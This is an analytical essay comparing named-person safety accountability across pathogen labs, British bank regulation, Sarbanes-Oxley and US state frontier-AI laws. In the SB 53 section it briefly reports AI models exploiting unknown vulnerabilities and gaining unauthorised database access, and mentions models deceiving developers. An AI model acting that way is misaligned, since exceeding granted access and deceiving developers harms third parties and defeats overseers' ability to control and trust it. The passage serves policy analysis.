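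Merial treated its waste before sending it through the site's drains to the institute's plant for final treatment. This did not necessarily kill all the virus, so the drains between the two had to be sound. But tree roots had pierced the pipes and manhole covers were badly sealed, according to The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*. Heavy rain then probably brought the virus to the surface. HSE thought contractors' lorries had carried contaminated soil off the site in late July and along a road near the first infected farm.

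In its final report in September 2007, HSE concluded that live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial's buildings. But it found that Merial had met its responsibility to treat the waste first (Farmers Weekly, *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published*, 2007). HSE could not say with certainty which of the two laboratories was responsible for the outbreak. In a separate review, Professor Brian Spratt criticised "complacent" inspection and record-keeping.

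People at the site had known about problems with the drains for years. WSWS (2007), a socialist news site, reported that Channel 4 News had obtained a July 2004 letter in which Merial described the problems to Defra. The environment secretary, Hilary Benn, acknowledged a long-standing dispute between Merial and the institute over who should pay for repairs. WSWS is partisan, but its account fits the physical evidence that the pipes had been deteriorating for a long time.

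The operations director at Kettle Creek could have had the cabinet repaired with one telephone call. At Pirbright, either organisation could have paid to repair the drains, but each had a reason to wait for the other. Defra could have made the repair a condition of their licences, but that would have meant putting pressure on an institute whose work it also funded, and the government might have ended up paying for the repair.

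Giving each organisation an American-style Responsible Official might not have solved this. Merial's official could truthfully have reported that the company treated its waste as required, and the institute's official might have concentrated on its own buildings. A named official would have helped only if their responsibilities clearly included the pipes between the two organisations and they had the money to repair them. On a shared site, somebody first has to decide who is responsible for what.

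No prosecution followed. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove which organisation had released the virus, and Merial could have pointed to HSE's finding that it had treated its waste properly. Either organisation could also have argued that the licensing department had known about the drains and let the work continue. In 2009 the High Court rejected civil claims from farmers whose animals had stayed healthy but who had lost money because of the restrictions on moving livestock.

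As at Birmingham, official reviews found serious failures and no court convicted anyone. The public reaction differed because Pirbright had no single professor for the press to focus on, so people mainly blamed institutions and the minister. This was probably fairer to the people who worked there, but it also meant that no individual had to explain in court why the drains had gone unrepaired since 2004.

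### A new regulator

The government then asked Sir Bill Callaghan to review the regulation of pathogens. According to HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens*, he recommended that HSE take over inspection and enforcement for both human and animal pathogens. He also recommended a single legal framework for human pathogens, animal pathogens and genetically modified organisms. The government accepted both recommendations.

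The change of regulator took several years. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008* (2008) describes the order as a new enforcement framework that would allow HSE to take the lead. HSE began inspecting and enforcing that year, while Defra and the Scottish and Welsh governments continued to issue licences. HSE took over licensing on 1 April 2015, according to its *Specified Animal Pathogens and SAPO Licensing Requirements*. This largely removed the conflict of interest at Pirbright, because the department that funds animal disease research no longer licenses the institute. The separation is incomplete because, when a laboratory appeals against an HSE notice under the 2008 order, someone appointed by the environment secretary considers the appeal and the secretary makes the final decision.

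The single legal framework has made less progress. In its 2024 guidance, HSE still tells laboratories to check two separate classifications for a pathogen that infects both animals and people, and to apply the stricter one. The contained use regulations also apply if the laboratory genetically modifies the pathogen, and the 2001 act applies if the pathogen is on the security list. The same university may then be licence holder, employer and occupier, and its managers could face different penalties for a single accident depending on which law the prosecutor chose.

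The licence conditions now require a licence holder that shares premises to exchange information with the other occupants and to make written arrangements to co-operate with them in preventing leaks. At Pirbright, this condition would have given an inspector good reason to ask the institute and Merial for a document showing who maintained the drains. If they had none, HSE could have served an improvement notice on each of them without waiting for a leak or working out whose virus was in the pipe.

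The guidance comes closest to a named-individual duty in its recommendations on repairs. When monitoring reveals a fault, the licence holder should assign the repair to a particular person and set a completion date. This is narrower than responsibility for a whole laboratory, and it is much easier to tell whether the person has done it. But the guidance is not binding, and the person assigned to the repair may still have to ask someone else for the money.

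## Personal accountability in British banks and US financial reporting

British banks must write down who is responsible for what across their whole business, whereas HSE only advises laboratories to name the person responsible for a repair. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms, also makes the named people answerable to a regulator. Since 2002, a narrower US rule has required the chief executive and finance chief of each listed company to certify that its accounts are accurate. Researchers and regulators have studied both regimes far more closely than pathogen law.

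### How the British regime works

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises whether banks and insurers are financially sound, and runs the regime jointly with the FCA.

A bank must decide that its candidate is fit and proper for a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk, before it applies for approval. The candidate normally cannot start until the regulators agree. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. According to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected one. Firms probably withdrew some applications that the PRA would otherwise have rejected.

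Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm draws up a map showing how the statements fit together. The firm must also assign certain prescribed responsibilities, including outsourcing and whistleblowing, to one or more senior managers. If Kettle Creek were a bank, the operations director's statement would probably mention equipment maintenance, and she would have known this years before the cabinet failed.

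Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. In 2013 Parliament passed legislation that would have required a manager whose area broke the rules to prove that he or she had taken such steps. The Treasury dropped this reversal of the burden of proof before the regime started, so the regulator must prove that the manager fell short. The regulator can then impose an unlimited fine on the manager or ban him or her from working in finance.

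The regime also covers a much larger group of staff below the senior managers who could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The regulator does not approve these staff, but their employer must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. US certificates, by contrast, concern a company's accounts.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and operate. TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The customer data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December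 to resolve it fully.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, and his statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable. The PRA could therefore tell from these records who had been in charge, whereas a prosecutor investigating an accident at a British laboratory would have to work it out from old emails.

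According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS sent a letter on 5 April 2018 expressing confidence that the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying on assurances from four important suppliers, one of which had not yet replied. Most of the assurances had caveats about unfinished work. The PRA found that Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined the assurances critically or ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he told TSB's board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

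The board's papers did not include the letter. The board relied on Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied on its suppliers. The PRA also criticised Abarca for not making TSB formally reassess SABIS after problems with some services that had moved to the platform early. Before joining TSB, he had been chief executive of the Spanish part of SABIS. The PRA did not treat this as a failing, but a cautious board might have asked someone else to check SABIS's promises.

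The PRA penalised Abarca for accepting a supplier's expectations as evidence that the work had been done. It did not find that he had been dishonest. He was not reckless, and had been instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date in November 2017.

To set the fine, the PRA took his income for the previous tax year, £777,357, and applied a rate of 15% for the seriousness of the breach. The PRA then reduced the resulting £116,600 by 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, or about 38 days' income before tax. The PRA considered increasing the amount for deterrence but decided this was unnecessary. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million, also after a discount for settling.

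The case shows the British duty working much as its designers intended. Abarca had a specific responsibility and the authority to carry it out, and the regulator could identify the step he missed. The case can teach other chief information officers that a supplier's letter isn't enough without test results. The fine was modest for someone on his pay, and being publicly named may well have hurt him more. When the US Inspector General blamed Responsible Officials for laboratory failures, he published their titles but not their names.

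### How often regulators use these powers

By September 2020, four and a half years after the regime began, the FCA had opened 34 investigations under it, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. Bovill, a consultancy that obtained the figures, thought they cast doubt on the regime's effectiveness because it covered almost 50,000 firms (MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020)). This is a little unfair, because about 48,000 of those firms had joined only in December 2019. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, but the cases it had finished mostly concerned breaches of older rules.

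The best-known early case was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the FCA and PRA together fined him £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later banned him over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and set a fine of about £1.1 million. Both cases concerned things Staley did himself or approved, which a regulator can prove more easily than a failure to supervise. Similarly, American prosecutors found it easier to charge a scientist over a parcel than a Responsible Official over a laboratory. Rundle (2021) observed in *The SMCR, five years on* that the type of case the regime's designers had envisaged had yet to emerge, and Abarca's case, which was of that type, came two years later.

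The law firm Macfarlanes noted that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and expected more fines within one to two years (Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*). But the FCA opened fewer new cases against senior managers after that, according to figures that another law firm, HSF Kramer (2024), obtained from the regulator.

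| Period | Cases opened | Cases closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| January to October 2024 | 1 | 16 |

The FCA was then concentrating on fewer investigations of all kinds, so the fall may be weak evidence of how bankers were behaving. Its interest in individuals has since revived somewhat. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, six of the FCA's 23 most recently opened cases concern only individuals, and the regulators acknowledge that the regime has worked more through deterrence than enforcement.

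Employers also report few offenders. A firm must tell the regulator when it disciplines somebody for breaking the conduct rules, whether by a written warning, dismissal or a cut in pay. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, who together held roughly 7,850 functions. It called the numbers modest. Senior managers may rarely have broken the rules, or their employers may have let them leave quietly, as British firms once did with their compliance officers.

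### Has conduct improved?

In early 2020 the PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Among respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of the teams that administer the regime inside firms said it had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour. 83% of senior managers reported an improvement in their own working practices and those of immediate colleagues.

All these figures come from what regulated people told their regulator about themselves and their industry. The PRA acknowledged the difficulty and advised "a degree of caution". Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. A bigger problem than the sample size is that a manager whose approval depends on the PRA has little reason to tell it that its main tool for controlling managers does nothing. The FCA's review has the same weakness.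 It consisted of interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms, and the FCA did not validate their answers (Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report*).

Some answers were less flattering and so perhaps more believable. Half the firms in the PRA survey thought the regime had made the industry more averse to risk. This could mean that managers refuse bad ideas, or that they spend their time writing memos to protect themselves. Some firms attributed the aversion to uncertainty about how much they needed to document.

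The Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than the leaders themselves to give a flattering answer, but their answers were still impressions, and the mix of staff taking part changed over the period.

Pay records are more direct evidence of conduct. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting the bonus of somebody responsible after nearly 400 serious events. However, the power to cut bonuses predates the regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent.

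*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) provides the missing comparison between bankers whose personal risk changed and similar bankers whose risk did not. It studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bank managers could lose their own money if the bank failed. New marital property laws shielded a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks run by men who married after the change, and so had less to lose, borrowed more and were more likely to break lending rules. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

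This is much stronger evidence than a survey would be that personal risk affects how bankers behave. But those bankers faced an automatic loss that could take much of a family's wealth. A modern senior manager faces a small chance of an investigation, followed by a fine that may equal a few weeks' income. The New England result makes it plausible that the British regime deters some misconduct and gives good reason to think a heavier or more certain penalty would deter more.

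### Lightening the regime

In July 2025 the government and both regulators began consulting on changes to the regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable. The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026 and were mostly administrative. For example, a criminal record check now stays valid for six months instead of three (FCA, 2026).

The larger changes need an act of Parliament. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposed removing from statute the annual certification of staff and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities. The regulators could then write their own, lighter rules on both. Several firms had told the government that the certificate had become a formality that added little to their existing records. Large employers said they carried out thousands of assessments a year. A minority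 of respondents said the process reinforced accountability below the top level, and worried that standards would slip in smaller firms.

On 22 October 2026, the regulators published detailed proposals that would end formal certification for about 139,000 people and save firms an estimated £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). For some senior posts, a firm would vet the candidate itself and notify the regulator instead of waiting for approval. These managers would still have the duty to take reasonable steps, and the regulator could still punish them.

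The FCA concedes that under the proposals it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that notification could let unsuitable people in. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers, wants the changes sooner (Recamara, 2026, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*). The consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to introduce the new rules in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the bill.

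The reforms mainly cut the paperwork for people below the senior managers. If they work as planned, they will preserve the most useful part of the regime, which is a clear allocation of responsibility and a duty to act on it. A case like Abarca's depends on both, and the PRA didn't need annual certificates to bring it. The loss of prior approval is riskier, because a regulator can block a bad appointment only if it learns of the appointment in time.

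### Who answers for AI in a bank

British regulators decided not to create a separate senior management function for AI. The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 says that senior managers' responsibilities already include any use of AI in the business areas they run. A head of mortgage lending is therefore responsible for a model that rejects applicants, while the chief of operations is responsible for the bank's technology more generally. When the regulators asked the industry about this in 2022, most respondents thought the existing arrangements were adequate.

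The approach fits the PRA's conclusion in 2020 that it should use existing responsibilities wherever possible instead of adding more. By then it had already issued guidance on who should be responsible for newer risks such as algorithmic trading and crypto assets. A good argument for this approach is that the head of mortgages can stop using a model that treats customers badly, while a "head of AI" might have to ask the head of mortgages to stop. A separate AI post would also give every other manager an excuse for not understanding the tools in their own departments.

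When several departments use the same model, the heads of mortgages, fraud detection and customer service may each assume that somebody else has tested it, much as Merial and the institute at Pirbright each waited for the other to repair the drains. If the model comes from an outside developer, the bank may also have little evidence beyond the developer's assurances. Abarca was in that position with SABIS. The PRA wrote in his case that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", so a manager who accepts a developer's safety claims without checking them is taking a risk.

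Managers may reasonably ask how much checking is enough for a system whose makers don't fully understand it. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) notes that the FCA is paying attention to how senior managers can meet their duties when their firms use AI. In October 2026, lawyers expected the FCA to act on failings it had found in more than 200 firms' use of AI (Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*). A case against an individual manager would clarify what counts as reasonable steps better than general guidance would.

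These rules apply to banks that use AI, but not to the companies that build it unless those companies are also regulated financial firms.

### Signing the accounts in America

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Chief executives of companies that collapsed in scandal tended to say they had left the accounts to others. Section 302 of the act makes that defence harder to use. The chief executive and finance chief must certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them.

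The prison terms for a knowingly false signature apply to a separate certification, and prosecutors have seldom sought them. The first big test was the case of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had inflated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and one of them, Weston Smith, went to prison on charges that included false certification. All five testified against the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who maintained that they had deceived him. In 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge.

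Scrushy's acquittal shows how much a certification case depends on proving that the executive knew the accounts were false. A prosecutor who can prove this can usually also charge securities fraud, which carries a similar or longer sentence. In theory, the certification offence adds most when an executive signed without checking the accounts, but that executive may not have known anything was wrong. A small number of convictions is therefore poor evidence about whether having to sign changes executives' behaviour.

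Another provision of the act applies regardless of what the executive knew. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, can make the chief executive and finance chief return a year's bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares, even if someone else committed the misconduct. In *Cohen v. Viray* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a company indemnify its executives against such a repayment. This liability is closer to the risk that New England bankers faced, since executives are liable because of their position and their employer cannot cover the loss.

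Studies of company accounts are more informative than the prosecutions. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that companies reported more cautiously once executives had to certify their accounts. They made fewer adjustments that raised profits, and recognised losses more quickly than gains. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found a similar fall in accounting manipulation, but also found that companies switched to managing their earnings by other means, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These tactics can hurt a business, but they don't make its accounts false, so an executive can still certify them truthfully.

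Neither study could isolate the effect of the signature. The same act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to test their financial controls, and the recent scandals had frightened executives and auditors anyway. The SEC created a cleaner test in the summer of 2002, when it ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found no detectable effect on share prices. Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked only at the 42 bank holding companies in the group and found that their shares rose around the time of certification. Outsiders find a bank's loans hard to value, so investors may learn more from a sworn statement about a bank than from one about a company whose business they already understand.

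A chief executive cannot personally check thousands of ledgers, so many companies introduced sub-certification, in which lower-level managers sign for their own figures before the chief executive signs for the whole. This can make each manager look for errors that nobody else would notice, but it can also shift blame down to those managers. Lowe, Pope and Samuels warned in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2015 that sub-certification may make employees less willing to report wrongdoing. A manager who reports fraud in figures he or she has already signed for has to admit that the signature was wrong.

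At Kettle Creek, the operations director might ask the safety officer to sign a monthly statement that every cabinet works. In the week the airflow failed, an honest officer would refuse, which might finally get the cabinet repaired, but a frightened one might sign and hope the engineer came soon. The American finance rules require the final signature from the two people with the most power to correct the accounts. A California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would likewise have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. If a company can satisfy such a rule by collecting signatures from staff who have no budget to fix problems, the senior officer has assurances much like those Abarca had from SABIS.

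## Designated senior personnel in US state AI laws

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an AI developer to designate senior personnel responsible for its safety rules and to have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance. None of the three state laws that followed requires the signature. New York enacted the designation clause in December 2025 but removed it by amendment three months later. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires outside auditors to assess a developer's senior safety personnel, but does not expressly require the developer to appoint any.

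### A signature under penalty of perjury

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March version of the bill. Under that version, a developer had to decide before training a powerful model whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to create a biological weapon. A developer that could exclude this had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Any other developer had to adopt safeguards, designate senior personnel to see that staff followed them, and send the state an annual certification signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

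The June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also required the annual certification to be made under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means stating something the signer knows to be false, and it carries up to four years in prison. The chief technology officer would have been in much the same position as the chief financial officer of a listed company, who can go to prison for lying in a certificate but not for an honest mistake.

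The committee's analysis lists the Chamber of Progress (a technology industry group) and a coalition of industry associations as opponents of the bill. Critics said that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. Wiener's office said opponents had misrepresented the clause, and it was right about the law, because failing to foresee misuse is not perjury.

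The critics had a better point about what a developer had to swear to. Under the March text, somebody would have had to certify why a model that did not yet exist would not be dangerous, whereas a finance chief certifies accounts for a period that has already ended. The June text relaxed the test to "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty, but it still required certification under oath.

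Wiener removed the penalty of perjury from SB 1047 in amendments of 15 August 2024. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. Certifications became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the attorney general because the amendments also dropped the new state body that would have received them. An officer who lied would still run some legal risk because, as Calvin noted, existing law on sending false documents to a public agency would still apply.

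Wiener's office argued that a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying. This is doubtful, because the same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The company would also have paid any civil penalty, whereas a perjury conviction could have sent the officer to prison.

### What the legislature passed

The bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept the designation clause. Before training a model, a developer had to ensure that its staff and contractors followed its safety protocol, in part by "designating senior personnel" to be responsible for this. As in pathogen licensing, someone would have been in place before the dangerous work started. But the state would not have vetted these people, and the bill didn't require the developer to send it their names or define "senior".

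It also gave the designated personnel no particular powers. A developer had to be able to shut down its training runs and every copy of the model it controlled, and had to describe in its protocol when it would do so. The company could choose anyone to give the shutdown order.

The audit clause partly made up for this. From January 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the auditor's report had to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The June text had made the senior personnel themselves responsible for conducting audits, with outside help where appropriate. A California State Assembly committee then proposed independent audits from 2028, and the final text brought the date forward by two years. This was an improvement, because senior personnel who audit their own work are unlikely to report that they lack the authority to do it.

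The signed statement also survived, and it was more useful than a bare promise. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed and the contact details of any third parties relied on. Carlos Abarca's single paragraph to TSB's board about its supplier's readiness would not have met this standard. The statement also had to assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent a disaster even if everyone followed it, so an officer could not simply certify that the company had complied with a weak plan.

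The signing officer did not have to be one of the designated personnel. At a large company, a head of safety might have done the daily work while the chief technology officer signed. This could have worked well, because the officer would have needed the head of safety's evidence and had the standing to get problems fixed. It could also have become a form of sub-certification, with the blame passing down to the head of safety.

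The bill's whistleblower protections covered corporate officers as well as ordinary employees. A chief technology officer who believed the company was breaking the law could have told the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully have retaliated.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of the law Newsom signed a year later.

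### California's governance practices

That law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, the ninth of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". In the copy that AGORA publishes, the statute does not require the company to name, designate or empower a particular person, or require any officer to sign anything.

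A developer could meet the governance requirement by describing a committee, or a safety officer with the power to delay a release, as some companies' frameworks do. The description has legal force because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty. If the company left the safety officer's post vacant, the attorney general could sue. But the company can also change the framework, and could abolish the post that way, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

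SB 53 makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance. A large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously within the company, and must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone a report accuses. Under the British finance rules, a senior manager who ignored such a report could be penalized personally. In California, the report might help the attorney general prove a case against the company, but the statute has no penalty for an executive who failed to act on it.

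Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law's text against ten principles, including accountability and governance, soon after it took effect. It found only "partial or vague alignment" and called the regime "foundational but limited". The score depends on the principles chosen, and a law written mainly to produce disclosures will do badly on any test of control. But the criticism fits the governance clause well, because a company can comply by describing almost any arrangement.

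### The first year of SB 53

Early evidence on SB 53 is more about how the state is setting up the system than how companies have behaved. A Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026 is meant to guide that work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It treats some basic questions as still open, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how the state should sort incident reports.

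They also argue that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. During the law's first year, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Yet the statute's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model broke into a database without hurting anyone, the incident might not meet the definition.

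One of the report's contributors now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has moved to Anthropic. These roles make them well informed, but perhaps also more sympathetic to the law's approach than an outsider would be.

California's first official figures are due in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must report on safety incidents and the attorney general on whistleblower disclosures. Both reports will be anonymised and will combine information from different companies, so they won't show whether developers with a named safety officer had fewer incidents than those without one.

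Researchers could try that comparison with the published frameworks, since some developers name such a post and others are not required to. They would have to be careful, because a company that voluntarily creates a strong safety post was probably already more cautious. It may also report more incidents because somebody is looking for them.

### How New York dropped its senior personnel

New York's RAISE Act initially resembled California's SB 1047. The March 2025 bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), required each large developer to write a safety protocol that would "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". An outside auditor would assess each year how the developer had designated and empowered these personnel, a requirement worded almost identically to the one in SB 1047. The bill also protected employees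 who reported dangers, and counted corporate officers as employees for this purpose.

The bill the legislature passed in June no longer included the audit or the employee protections. The text on the New York State Senate website still required the protocol to designate senior personnel, and the developer needed the protocol in place before deploying a model. But no outsider would have checked whether those people had any authority. By contrast, the federal government inspects the laboratories it requires to appoint Responsible Officials.

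The public might not have learned the names of the designated senior personnel. A developer had to publish its protocol, but it could redact information to protect employees' privacy, and it could have argued that this covered their names. Journalists and customers might then have seen only a job title. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required, so they would have known whom to contact.

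Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, after negotiating a replacement with lawmakers. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which by a simple count was 19 March, so New York may have had a rule on senior AI safety personnel in force for eight days. Probably no one complied with it, since everyone involved knew the replacement was coming.

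The replacement, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out in full, repeals the 2025 text and substitutes a frontier AI framework much like California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the change brings the two states' laws closer together. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which is slightly stricter than describing how it approaches the subject. The governance clause is identical to California's and does not mention senior personnel.

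There is a reasonable case for matching California. A company that trains one model for the whole country gains little from writing two safety documents with different headings, and its staff can spend the time on safety instead. This supports using the same framework in both states, but it doesn't explain why New York couldn't have kept one extra line naming the person responsible for the framework.

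### Three contacts and a daily penalty

The amended act does require large developers to name some people. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's business names and addresses, its main owners, and the names and details of a first, second and third contact. For a private company, the owners include anyone with a stake of 5% or more.

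The first contact is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the office and other government bodies. This is the least demanding of the roles called "responsible". The contact need not know anything about AI safety, and no clause stops the company from naming three administrators. If Kettle Creek were an AI developer, the administrator who forwarded the safety officer's report could fill the post, and the operations director would still not be named.

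A reliable contact is still useful, and three named contacts are better than one. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The main contact's departure would probably count as a material change, so the office should learn that the person had left, though it would not learn why.

A developer must file a statement to operate lawfully in the state, which makes the requirement a little like a licence. However, the act does not let the office refuse a statement because the people named in it are unsuitable, or suspend one after an accident. If a US laboratory loses its Responsible Official, it must have another approved person to continue its work. An AI developer in New York that loses a named person only has to update its filing.

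After giving notice and holding a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, a small sum for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. The attorney general could also bring a separate civil action, since the disclosure statement is probably one of the documents that the act requires the developer to transmit.

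### What the financial regulator could add

The new office is one of the main differences between the New York act and California's, according to National Law Review. The office may adopt the rules needed to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It also decides the form and required contents of the disclosure statement.

Its parent department, the Department of Financial Services, has since 2017 required most of the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rule. Under amendments from 2023, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign. They must either certify that the firm materially complied in the previous year or sign an acknowledgment that it did not, which identifies the failures and gives a timetable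 for fixing them.

The acknowledgment is sensible because it gives an officer who cannot certify compliance something truthful to sign. On a form like New York's, the safety officer at Kettle Creek could have reported that one cabinet was broken and that the repair was due by Friday. The chief executive would also have had to sign it, which might have led to an earlier repair.

The cybersecurity rule applies to an AI developer only if the department also licenses it as a financial firm. But the new office could perhaps borrow the idea by requiring the disclosure statement to name the executive responsible for the frontier AI framework, and requiring that executive to sign it. The name and signature would arguably both be information that helps the office do its job.

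If the office ordered developers to appoint a safety executive with a budget and the power to stop a training run, a company could challenge the rule. It could argue that the act only permits additional reporting, and point out that lawmakers considered a senior-personnel clause and removed it. A court might well agree. It would be safer for the office to ask each developer who has the power to stop a training run, and let the company explain if nobody does.

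### What an Illinois auditor could check

Illinois requires an annual independent audit, reviving the part of SB 1047 that New York had dropped first. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

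The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation". The phrase is almost the same as in the California bill of 2024 and the first New York bill. "Such implementation" has no clear referent earlier in the audit clause but presumably means carrying out the framework. The drafters seem to have copied the phrase from a text in which a separate clause required the designation.

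The Illinois act does not expressly require developers to designate senior personnel. Its framework requirements mention governance practices, as in California, and its disclosure statement must include three contacts, as in New York. A regulator could argue that the act implies a duty to designate someone, because an auditor cannot assess a designation that does not exist. A developer could answer that the legislature could have written "shall designate" and did not. The developer's reading seems stronger, particularly since the act does not list failure to designate anyone as a violation.

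An auditor who found no designated person would still have to report that. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, along with a summary of the findings. A company would probably rather appoint someone than publish a finding that nobody is in charge of safety. The publication requirement may therefore be enough to get the post filled, but it does less to ensure that the person appointed has any power.

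An auditor can easily check the designation by asking for the letter of appointment, job description and start date, and by interviewing the person to confirm that they know about the job. It is harder to tell from documents whether the person is empowered. The auditor should ask for occasions when the safety lead objected to a release or asked for more time, and read the messages that followed. If the company overruled every objection, the auditor should ask who made the decision and whether that person's bonus depended on the launch date. The auditor should also seek an explanation if there were no objections in a year of major releases.

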